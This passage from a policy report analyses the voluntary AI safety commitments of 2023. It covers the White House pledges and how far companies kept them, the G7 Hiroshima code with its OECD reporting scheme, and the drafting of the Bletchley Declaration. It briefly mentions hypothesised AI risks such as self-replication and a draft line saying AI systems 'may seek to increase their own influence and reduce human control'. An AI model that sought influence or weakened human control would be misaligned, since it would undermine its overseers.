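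A law requiring companies to report to the public could also conflict with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects companies, to some extent, from having to publish things against their will. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023), a technology policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, cited *Washington Post v. McManus*, in which a court struck down a Maryland law that made online platforms publish information about the political ads they carried. Nonnecke argued that a law forcing AI companies to open up their data and models could face the same objection, while a voluntary promise avoids it. The argument relies on an analogy, and American law already requires companies to disclose many things, from ingredients to financial results. Still, it shows why a White House lawyer might have seen advantages in a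 pledge even if Congress had been willing to act.

Officials also lacked the knowledge to write a good testing rule. The White House admitted it had no way of knowing whether a given AI product was safe, according to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge*. Prabhakar called this "a bad place to be in". A legal duty to red-team would have needed a definition of adequate red-teaming, and the companies were better placed than any agency to supply one.

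The administration could still ask Congress for a law, and when Biden announced the pledges, he said AI would require new laws, regulations and oversight.

### A first step or a light touch

The strongest evidence that the pledges were meant to prepare for binding rules is in the preface that the White House published with them in July. There the administration, speaking for itself, wrote that the commitments "are only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies' list below the preface uses milder wording, describing the commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". A company could accept this wording while hoping that the policy regime would consist of guidelines.

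The companies also say only that they "intend" to keep the pledges until regulation is in place, so a company that later dropped them would not contradict the text. The list does not specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that European or Californian rules had ended its promise to the White House.

In September the administration called the pledges "an important bridge to government action" and repeated that it was preparing an executive order and pursuing legislation. "Government action" is vaguer than "binding obligations", since it could mean instructions to federal agencies that bind no company. But in July Zients had said he wanted legislation to "hardwire these actions so that they're enduring", and his deputy, Bruce Reed, had said the government would have to do a lot more. Zients also told Bloomberg Government that the White House had to work out "the next round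 of commitments as the technologies change", so he expected further pledges as well as laws.

In December 2024, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, described the administration's approach quite differently. Speaking at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he argued that technologies usually progress faster once somebody sets rules of the road, and that these rules are usually "non-regulatory, as we've done" (CSIS transcript, *International AI Policy*, 2024). He gave the example of railways, where companies and the government agreed on safety standards and trains then ran faster with fewer accidents. He said the administration had "tried to take a light touch on AI", including in the executive order.

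If Buchanan was describing what the administration had wanted all along, the promises of binding obligations in 2023 were mostly for show. But he had reasons to put it this way. The administration had 42 days left, and Donald Trump's campaign had promised to revoke the executive order. Asked which parts of the order had to survive, Buchanan predicted "far more continuity than not continuity" and said that the ideas were not particularly partisan. Calling the policy light made sense if he hoped a Republican successor would keep it. Congress had also not passed a general AI law, so "non-regulatory" accurately described the result, whatever anyone had intended. And he was discussing the administration's AI policy in general, not the pledges in particular.

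The officials who spoke in July 2023 also had an incentive to say that something stronger would follow, because they were announcing promises that nobody could enforce and needed to answer criticism. But their statements are better evidence of the administration's aims in 2023 than Buchanan's remarks, because several officials spoke, they did so at the time of the decision, and they asked for specific things, such as regulatory authority and money for experts. Their statements show a general wish for legislation. None of the officials named a bill that would turn the eight promises into law or a date by which Congress should pass one, and the White House would not give a timetable for its own executive order.

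### How much the pledges asked companies to change

Accounts differ on how much the pledges would change what companies did. Bloomberg Government reported that the package formalised and expanded some measures that major AI firms had already adopted. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, in an AI newsletter, suggested that the companies might already be following most of the commitments. According to FedScoop, a White House official told reporters that the commitments would change the companies' behaviour in some cases.

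Both accounts can be true, because the eight promises vary a great deal. A company that sells AI models has good reason to publish what they can do, and Wang and colleagues found that all sixteen signatories did so. Companies could satisfy the promise on outside reports of flaws by adding AI systems to a bug bounty programme they already had. They also promised to develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, which most of them would have pursued as a business anyway.

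Other commitments were more demanding. Few companies would choose to share information about dangerous capabilities with competitors and the government, since it could help a rival or draw regulators' attention. Monitoring staff for signs of theft is expensive and unpopular. Testing for every risk on the list, from chemical weapons to self-replication, required experts whom few AI companies employed.

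The promise to set up or join a forum may have described an existing plan rather than changed what the companies did. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, five days after the announcement. Four large companies seldom create an organisation that quickly, so they had probably planned it before they signed or during the negotiations. Amazon and Meta, which had made the same promise in July, joined in May 2024.

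The scope clause made the July pledges even weaker at signing, because the companies would not have to act on the promises about testing, model weights and public reports until they had a new model ready.

### What the companies did afterwards

No outside body checked whether the companies kept their word, so journalists tried to do so on the first anniversary. *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. The Benton Institute's summary *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* reported progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but added that it was unclear what the commitments themselves had changed. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called the companies' adherence "patchy".

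Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase taken word for word from the text. One is whether the company has an insider threat detection programme. With sixteen companies, this gave 480 questions. They considered only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports, and gave a point whenever they found enough evidence. Two researchers scored every question separately, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

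The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 per cent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues doubted that two extra months explained this difference, since both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something. They suspected that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the high scores reflect which companies the White House invited first more than the effect of signing.

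The companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but only 17 per cent fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) Companies also scored poorly on several promises that were commercially unattractive to keep. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, and only those two documented red-teaming for all the listed risks. Only Anthropic described an insider threat programme. This pattern resembles what Downs and colleagues would predict, with companies complying well where promises were easy to keep. However, the activities with poor results are also ones that outsiders can hardly observe.

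A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish such evidence. A company may keep an excellent programme for catching insiders secret to avoid helping them, or may be unable to publish information it received in confidence from a government or another company. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

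The scores can also be too high. Four of the 30 indicators concern the labelling of AI-generated audio and images, and companies that made no audio or image models could get those points without doing anything. Those four points are worth 13 percentage points, as much as Apple scored in total. Companies also received credit for a constructive step even when they did something else that worked against it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

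Much of the uncertainty comes from the wording of the pledges. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 questions, or 76 per cent. Two people answering by coin flip would agree about 50 per cent of the time, so this is considerable disagreement between trained readers of the same text. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguity of the commitments as a main cause. For example, it is unclear what a company must do to have "advanced privacy".

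The study cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledges. That would require their plans from before July 2023, or a group of similar companies that the White House never approached. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require each company to report, say after six months, what it has done for each commitment and what it changed because of the commitments.

### The critics and the case for the pledges

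On the day the commitments were announced, Axios noted that there seemed to be no benchmarks for judging whether a company had met its pledges, and that the White House could not provide a timeline for external checks. The commitments also left out several disputed subjects, including the data used to train models, payment for its creators, and AI's effect on jobs. James Steyer, the head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told O'Brien and Miller that many tech companies had failed to keep voluntary pledges in the past.

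Others objected to the companies' role. In *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), a report carried by Michigan Public, the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa argued that corporate leaders should take part in the discussion but not lead it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, said that established firms like such arrangements because they can shape them to their own benefit while newcomers have no say. The administration also met civil rights and union leaders, but only the companies had to agree to the text. This arguably gave the industry a veto, though it did not write the pledges alone, since Neuberger had asked for watermarking.

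A more serious charge is that the pledges would delay legislation. Axios thought they could give Congress a reason to go slow on the tougher bills then before it. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* that the pledges might guide future regulation or might forestall it by making Congress feel less urgency. The firm added that US legislators were still gathering information and were not close to passing a national AI law. If so, the pledges can have caused only a small part of the delay. On the regulatory-threat model, it would also mean that the companies had little fear of regulation and so little reason to offer much.

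Nonnecke's defence of the pledges starts from the same political weakness. Soon after the announcement, Tech Brew (2023) quoted her complaint that the United States kept relying on voluntary measures while the European Union was about to pass a comprehensive law. Six days later she published an article calling the commitments a "game changer". The two positions are compatible, because she accepted that the pledges looked weak beside European law. She argued that party politics and a preference for free markets often block AI legislation in the United States, so the pledges "may well be the strongest possible steps" there. She also thought they would help the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, because the companies' tests and reports would produce documents it could use as evidence.

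### Whether a broken pledge could count as deception

The FTC might be able to enforce the pledges themselves. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary published four days after the announcement, makes this case. The FTC Act prohibits companies from deceiving consumers, which can include breaking a promise made in a privacy policy, in a blog post or at a public event. Senior executives had publicly agreed to a published list of commitments at the White House. Some companies repeated the promises themselves, and OpenAI posted the full list on its website.

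The FTC has applied the law to voluntary principles before. It brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two former arrangements for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. It has also challenged companies that said they followed the advertising industry's own code. Vague wording does not necessarily protect a company, because the FTC considers a statement's overall impression on a reasonable consumer. The American states have almost identical powers.

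The argument is sound in principle, but it is hard to apply to the pledges. A company that claims to comply with a data programme is describing what it does now. Most of the White House commitments concern future conduct, and failing to carry out a plan is not a lie unless the company never meant to carry it out or later claimed that it had. The commentary gives testing and public reporting as examples of promises that the FTC could enforce at once. But both fall under the scope clause, so no company could break them before it released a model more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which would be difficult for a commitment such as an insider threat programme because few people choose a chatbot on that basis.

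According to the commentary, the FTC "probably will" find ways to enforce the pledges, but the agency does not appear to have brought a case against any signatory for breaking them.

Even a successful case would not have made the commitments binding in the usual sense. The legal duty would have come from the FTC Act, which requires companies to be truthful about their conduct but not to test anything. A company could have avoided liability for its future conduct by publicly withdrawing its promise.

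No signatory is known to have openly abandoned the commitments. Amazon told the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, that it was still investing in safety and security in line with them. In March 2025 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from the web page where it tracked its voluntary pledges. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the removal was unintentional and that the company still followed them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). In July 2026 the entries on Anthropic's page for risk assessment, cybersecurity and public reporting linked the company's practices to the G7 code and to later pledges, but not to the White House commitments.

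## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct

Seven governments and the European Union had to agree on the Hiroshima code, though they were pursuing very different AI policies at home. No company had to sign it, but much of its wording came from the pledges that the White House had secured from seven American companies in July.

### Vestager's proposal and the drafting of the code

On 31 May 2023, eleven days after the Hiroshima communiqué, American and European ministers met in Luleå, Sweden, for the Trade and Technology Council, a forum where the EU and the United States try to coordinate their policies. Margrethe Vestager, the vice-president of the European Commission (the EU's executive) responsible for digital policy, proposed a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies to fill the gap while legislators finished new laws. She told reporters that the EU's own AI Act would take effect in two and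 a half to three years at best (Blenkinsop, *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks*, 2023). "That is obviously way too late," she said. "We need to act now."

This is the plainest statement of the speed explanation, and it came from an official who clearly did not object to binding rules, since the Commission had proposed the AI Act two years earlier. But it only explains why the EU wanted a voluntary code, which made sense there as an interim measure because a law was due to replace it. The United States had no comparable law on the way, so the code could easily become permanent there.

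Mark Scott, a Politico journalist who covered the meeting, said in Hendrix's *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting* (2023) that he thought the ministers wanted to do something about generative AI after ChatGPT, or "to be seen to be doing something". Over lunch, Vestager handed the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, a two-page note that the Commission had written. The plan was to turn it into a transatlantic code and present that to the G7 in the autumn.

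Vestager had hoped for a draft within weeks and a final version "very, very soon", but the code took five months. On 7 September the G7's digital ministers agreed at a virtual meeting to develop guiding principles and a code, according to ITPro's *G7 outlines “innovation friendly” AI code of conduct*. They released draft principles on 13 October, and the Commission gave the public one week to comment, the law firm Covington noted. The code came out ten days after the comment period closed. Shortly before its release, Vestager's colleague Věra Jourová described it at a forum in Kyoto as a bridge until regulation was in place, Foo (2023) reported.

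On 1 December the ministers endorsed a larger package, the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* lists its four parts: an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, twelve guiding principles for everyone who develops or uses AI, the code for developers, and joint projects on subjects such as labelling AI-generated content. The code expands on every principle except the twelfth, which concerns the responsible use of AI. The package created no legal duties either, but it let Japan finish the work before its year as G7 president ended.

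### The eleven actions

The G7 code is eight pages long and lists eleven actions, each with a heading and a few paragraphs of detail. Eight of the actions cover the same subjects as the eight White House promises.

| | What the G7 governments ask developers to do | Matching White House promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test systems before and after release, partly through independent outsiders, and reduce the risks they find | Testing |
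| 2 | Look for flaws, incidents and misuse after release | Outside reports of flaws |
| 3 | Publish reports on capabilities, limits and test results | Public reporting |
| 4 | Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers | Information sharing |
| 5 | Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk | None |
| 6 | Secure model weights, servers and data, and detect insider threats | Model weights |
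| 7 | Mark AI-generated content where technically feasible | AI-generated content |
| 8 | Research safety and social risks and invest in reducing them | Research on social risks |
| 9 | Develop AI for problems such as climate change, health and education | Social benefit |
| 10 | Help develop international technical standards and use them | None |
| 11 | Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | None |

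The code is stronger in one respect than the American pledges, which did not commit companies to act on their test results. The G7 governments say that developers should reduce the risks that testing reveals, and that nobody should develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". A company that knowingly released a dangerous model without safeguards would clearly be ignoring the code.

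Most cases would be harder to judge because the drafters did not define a substantial risk or name anyone to decide whether a system poses one. They also used the word "appropriate" about thirty times, asking developers to take "appropriate" measures, maintain "appropriate" documentation and share information with public authorities "as appropriate". Some of this flexibility is sensible in a text addressed to universities as well as Google, but it lets a developer defend almost any level of effort.

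Governments have even more freedom, because jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to implementing the actions. A government could write the code into a statute, repeat it in guidelines or do nothing with it. The code is meant for use while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". This phrase is weak evidence of preparation for binding rules, because the "and/or" means that more detailed voluntary guidelines would be enough, and "governance" can include almost anything.

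### What the drafters took from the White House

Ben Buchanan said in his December 2024 talk at CSIS that the code was "built heavily upon the voluntary commitments" of American companies, and a comparison of the two texts supports his claim.

| Subject | White House commitments, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Test the ways systems can "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | Test the ways systems can "enable vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" |
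| Insider threats | Set up "a robust insider threat detection program" as strong as the protection of the company's most valuable trade secrets | The same phrase and the same standard |
| Marking AI-generated content | For audio and images, include "an identifier of the service or model that created the content" | The same phrase, for content in general, but only "where technically feasible" |

The clauses on cyberattacks share the caveat that such abilities can also be useful for defence. The sentences are too similar for two groups of drafters to have written them independently.

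The borrowing also helps explain why parts of the code read as though developers had already agreed to it. Its first action refers to "organizations making these commitments", which closely follows the White House wording, "companies making this commitment". The G7's drafters seem to have only partly adapted the sentence.

The code also adds risks for developers to consider, including that models could train other models, that one event could set off a chain reaction that harms an entire city, and that models could threaten democratic values. Action 11 deals with copyright, which the White House commitments left out and the G7 leaders had put on their agenda in May. The code only encourages developers to respect intellectual property, whereas much of the rest tells them what they "should" do.

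The EU and the United States can both claim some credit for the code. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* dates the Commission's work on it to the Luleå meeting. Vestager's proposal there probably put a voluntary code on the G7's agenda, but the most specific clauses came from the United States.

Buchanan described the method as "taking the input from our industry, using that as the basis for international agreement". By starting from a text that companies had already accepted, the governments gave them considerable influence over what the code contained. Their use of that text is weaker evidence that companies determined the code's legal form, because haste alone would explain it. The G7 leaders issued the code less than eight weeks after their ministers had agreed to develop one, and a list that the leading developers had accepted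 was the quickest starting point.

### Why the G7 was unlikely to agree binding rules

The G7 has no founding treaty, no permanent staff and no procedure for making law. A different member runs it each year and supplies the officials, and all members must agree to everything it publishes. They could have negotiated a treaty elsewhere, but they would have had to settle a disagreement that the code let them avoid.

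The EU was finishing a statute with penalties, and Canada's government had proposed one in 2022, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, for "high-impact" uses of AI. Japan, which chaired the negotiations, relied on guidelines for business and, like the United States, took a more hands-off approach than the EU in order to help its economy grow, according to Foo. Members of the US Congress had introduced nearly 80 draft bills on AI by CSIS's count, but Scott told Hendrix that no legislation would pass before 2024. He expected that the EU and the United States would find it difficult to agree on even a voluntary code that went "beyond platitudes."

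Scott also pointed to commercial interests. The companies that had invested most in AI were American. European officials saw that these firms might dominate the market, while the White House had good reasons to consult them and protect their lead. Strict treaty duties would have fallen mainly on American companies, and the United States was the country least able to ratify such a treaty.

The Europeans disagreed among themselves too. In November 2023, less than three weeks after the G7 published the code, Euractiv (2023) reported that France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models (the large models on which other AI products run) in the AI Act, through codes of conduct without a system of sanctions. Three G7 members that were about to be bound by the Act therefore opposed penalties for the systems that the Hiroshima code covers. With Japan and the United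 States, at least five of the seven members either opposed binding rules with sanctions for these systems or were in no position to adopt them.

If the G7 could make treaties, it would probably have produced a similar text, or a binding one with very little in it. This supports one version of the shallow-consensus explanation, in which the governments largely agreed on what a careful developer does but disagreed on whether the law should require it. A voluntary code was the only kind of text that let them avoid deciding. Vestager's argument about speed appears to have been sincere, but more time would not have removed this disagreement.

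### Who wanted monitoring

Vestager initially wanted something stricter. In a tweet after the Luleå meeting, she mentioned external audits as an idea for the code, and Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reported that she wanted international standards on risk audits. In an audit, an outsider would have checked a company's practices against the standard. The final code instead recommends "independent external testing" of AI systems. This is useful, but an outsider can test a model without finding out whether its developer has an insider threat programme or reports incidents.

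Instead of audits, the governments promised to develop proposals for tools that would help organisations "stay accountable". In the next sentence they were more hesitant, referring to monitoring mechanisms "which we may explore to develop". The difference looks like a compromise between governments that wanted monitoring and governments that did not, though it could also be the work of tired drafters. The Commission is the only participant known to have proposed audits. The public record does not appear to show which government, if any, resisted them.

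Italy made monitoring a priority of its 2024 G7 presidency. At Trento in March, ministers agreed to introduce tools for monitoring how organisations apply the code, but only those that "commit to these outcomes on a voluntary basis", as quoted by CAIDP. A developer could therefore avoid monitoring by not endorsing the code. The G7 then asked the OECD, which has the staff the G7 lacks, to design a scheme. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested it between July and September 2024.

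Better evidence of resistance comes from participants in the scheme at this later stage. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the organisations that had filed reports, mostly Japanese companies and four American ones, and held a consultation meeting. Their proposal to rank or score the reports met with objections, according to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a review by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) Bogen and colleagues suspect that some companies are reluctant to make the reports easier to compare because this could expose weaknesses relative to their peers.

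### What the companies report and who checks it

The scheme opened in February 2025, and the OECD published the first 19 reports in April, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, though Bogen and colleagues date their publication to the beginning of May. The reports came almost two years after Vestager had said there was no time to wait. The AI Act's binding duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, only about three months after these first voluntary reports. Developers could follow the code from the day the G7 published it, but nobody was collecting evidence of whether they did.

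The original version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions under seven headings. They covered, among other things, how an organisation classifies types of AI risk and how it tests whether a system is ready to leave development. Companies answered in their own words and at whatever length they chose. Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's report at 60 pages and Anthropic's at 10.

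OECD staff check only that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has provided working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance" of the answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The organisation itself attests that its information is accurate, and being listed does not certify that it follows the code. The OECD can remove an organisation from the public list for giving false information or acting inconsistently with its report, but it does not look for such cases, so an outsider would have to discover them.

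Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports filed by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people in the field and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and often didn't say whether they were already doing something or only planning to. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents, which companies can later change.

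The questions were partly to blame, because many asked whether the organisation does a certain thing, and a company can truthfully answer that it has a privacy policy without revealing what is in it. The developers of the largest models, which had the most staff to write detailed answers, sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and relied on documents they had already published.

Participants reported some benefits, such as finding gaps in their own procedures and working out who was responsible for what. These benefits are plausible, especially at companies with no safety team, but they are self-reported by organisations that had chosen to take part.

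### Which developers take part

Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven were American. None came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, even though Italy had led the work on monitoring. The scheme also attracted organisations far from frontier AI development, including a preparatory school in South Korea and three businesses with fewer than ten employees.

Five of the seven original White House signatories had filed reports, namely Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. Of all sixteen signatories, only these five and Salesforce had done so. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere had not. Chinese developers were ineligible because the scheme is open only to organisations based in countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that have adopted the OECD's AI recommendation, and China meets none of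 these conditions.

Even among the seventeen organisations on the task force that advised the OECD on the scheme's design, fewer than half filed a report. A developer gains little from filing one. Customers may hardly notice, and Bogen and colleagues recommend that governments count a good report in a company's favour when awarding contracts or funding, which suggests that few governments do so now.

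The OECD launched a simpler second version on 28 May 2026. It has more tick-box questions and treats companies that build models separately from those that only use them. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and, for the first time, Mistral and Cohere. Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list. France held the G7 presidency that year, and many of the new names were French, among them the Paris transport operator RATP. Nine of the organisations that reported in the first round were Japanese. Participation therefore seems to depend a good deal on which governments ask their companies to join.

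The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) recorded 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026, so about twenty or more of the organisations that had pledged had not yet filed one. The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September for its next review, then extended the deadline to 15 January 2027.

The new questions produce more usable information. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) counted 26 organisations that build or deploy AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of them reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described risk assessments that look beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. An outsider would have needed a lot of guesswork to get such figures from the first reports. The figures still depend entirely on what the organisations chose to report.

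### Consensus and compatibility

*The Illusion of International Consensus* (Schildkraut and Millar, 2024), written by two Arnold & Porter lawyers for companies planning how to comply with AI rules in several countries, gives the sharpest criticism of the code. The text of the code strongly supports this criticism. A company would be badly mistaken to take the common text as a sign of common rules. For example, all seven G7 governments have agreed that a developer should test a new model for dangerous cyber capabilities. A developer that skips the test can be fined under the EU AI Act if the model is among the most capable. In Japan it would have departed from official guidance, and in the United States it might at most have broken a promise.

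Defenders of the code mainly argue that the G7 was aiming for interoperability rather than common rules, so that work a company does to satisfy one country's rules would also help it satisfy another's. CSIS argued that most companies building advanced AI are based in G7 countries and that compatible rules would spare them duplicate costs. Even a non-binding code could help, because governments could refer to it in new laws, companies could write it into contracts, and courts could consult it when judging whether a developer had been negligent. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, also saw the code as a basis for a common framework. American officials had heard a similar request from industry. Buchanan said companies did not want "193 standards around the world".

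These are good reasons to want a common text, but they do not show that the code made national systems compatible. CSIS itself found that the code closely matched policies the G7 members already had, so it largely recorded existing overlap. Better evidence would be a government changing its rules to fit the code, or accepting a company's OECD report in place of its own paperwork. The OECD warns participants that taking part does not amount to compliance with other frameworks. A developer that files a report still has to meet each country's requirements separately, although it can presumably reuse some of the work.

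EU law may also be causing companies to converge. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'* (Hersey, 2025) noted that the first reports varied widely but that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of firms to follow EU rules worldwide because separate practices for each market cost more. If that happened here, binding EU law caused some of the convergence that the code's supporters credit to the G7's voluntary guidance.

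Japan set up a Friends Group for countries that support the Hiroshima process, and its membership grew from 49 countries and regions in May 2024 to 66 by March 2026, according to CAIDP. Joining commits a government to very little, so this growth is a poor measure of the agreement's depth. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the code was shallow for governments from the start, since none of them had to change a policy to agree to it. For developers, the depth varied. OpenAI had already accepted most of the content in July 2023, while a Japanese telephone company that had never written a policy on AI risk may have needed to make substantial changes.

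The G7 has made little use of later chances to go further. In June 2025, CAIDP urged the leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. At their summit in Canada that month, the leaders launched a plan to speed up AI adoption. Shamir and Khullar wrote in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (2025) that the governance of the most capable models was mostly absent from the discussions. The American government had changed by then. In December 2025, the G7's digital ministers asked the OECD to make the reports published under the code's reporting scheme easier to understand.

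## The Bletchley Declaration

The G7 governments are allies, but the Bletchley Declaration also needed the agreement of China, two weeks after the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips there. The governments settled on a text that describes the danger in strong terms but commits them to very little.

### What the governments affirmed and resolved

The declaration starts with points that no government was likely to dispute: AI "should" be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, and it could improve public services such as health and education. The governments then turn to AI already used in fields such as housing, employment and justice. They list concerns including privacy, bias and deceptive content, and "affirm the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

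On frontier AI, the governments agree that substantial risks "may arise" if people deliberately misuse the most capable models or if control over the models fails. They relate the control problem to "alignment with human intent", meaning whether a system does what its builders or users want. They are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

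The governments called it urgent to address problems of privacy and bias, but for catastrophic harm they called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of possible actions against them. A government could satisfy the statement on catastrophic harm by funding research and doing nothing else. The governments explained this caution by saying that the capabilities behind the risks are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

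The word "resolve" appears four times in the declaration. The governments resolve to work together for safe AI, to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks and extend it to more countries, to support a network of scientific research, and to keep up a global dialogue. These resolutions concern dealings between governments, and none requires a government to make a developer do anything. The strongest wording is a resolution to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", in which "as appropriate" qualifies only "act". The UK Government's published text contains "as appropriate" three times (for acting on risks, involving partners and collaborating on policies) and "where appropriate" twice.

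On regulation, the governments "recognise that countries should consider the importance of" a pro-innovation and proportionate approach. A country could satisfy this by considering such an approach, without adopting it. They also "note the relevance" of cooperating, where appropriate, on common principles and codes of conduct. The G7 had published such a code two days earlier, but the declaration does not name it. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which the UK government issued as host, does mention the code and records an expectation that it would become a baseline for leading developers.

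The word "must" occurs once. Safety "must be considered across the AI lifecycle", though the sentence does not specify who must consider it.

### What changed in the drafting

The best public evidence about the drafting is a version dated 16 October, which Britain circulated to the other countries. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, quoted several passages from it and reported that officials aimed to settle the wording by 25 October. Several of those passages were different in the final text.

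| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text of 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| How people should build and use AI | AI "must be designed, developed, deployed, and used" responsibly | AI "should be" |
| Importance of misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks may arise" |
| What loss of control means | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
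| Source of catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Systems whose developers have a special responsibility | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |

Most of the changes make the text less alarming. The largest removed the claim that AI systems may seek influence of their own, probably the most disputed claim in the draft. But the final text kept the phrase "even catastrophic" and the "particularly strong responsibility" of developers.

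These edits changed how the governments described the risk more than what they agreed to do about it. None of the quoted passages would have bound a government or a company. Even changing "must" to "should" removed no legal duty, because the draft sentence did not name anyone who had to comply. On 4 September, Britain had published five objectives for the summit, including a shared understanding of the risks and a process for international collaboration, but a treaty was not among them. It therefore seems likely that nobody proposed binding language in the first place.

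The public accounts do not appear to show which government asked for which change, though Milligan and Deutsch reported that the European Commission wanted the agreed approach to fit its own legislation. The final text allows for "classifications and categorisations of risk", which suits the EU AI Act because the Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The same paragraph contains the term "pro-innovation", which the British government had used in the title of its 2023 white paper on AI regulation. The drafters seem to have accommodated both policies, different as they were.

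### Sunak's reasons for not legislating

Britain's reasons are especially important because it called the summit, chose its date and circulated the draft. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he asked why they had signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to the summit, which he announced in June.

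Sunak set out his policy in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, six days before the summit. He warned that AI could help people build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely and extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. He also argued that governments should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". Yet he announced no law, and said, "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*).

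Sunak gave two reasons for the policy. He called it "a point of principle", because his government would "always have a presumption to encourage" innovation. He also asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand".

Sunak's presumption in favour of innovation was opposition to early regulation. It does not fit the explanation that binding rules would have taken too long, or the explanation that the agreements were preparation for binding rules. A government in a hurry would still want binding rules and regret the delay, as Vestager did when she complained that the AI Act would arrive "way too late". If the government were preparing for binding rules, it would see the lack of them as temporary. Sunak's presumption would have applied even if he had had five years to negotiate, and it had no end date.

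Sunak's position comes closest to the part of the shallow-consensus explanation about parties unwilling to accept duties. His government had put £100 million into a taskforce to study the risks of AI, a sum he described as more than any other country had spent on AI safety. He wanted the state to understand the models, but he did not want to impose legal duties on the companies that made them.

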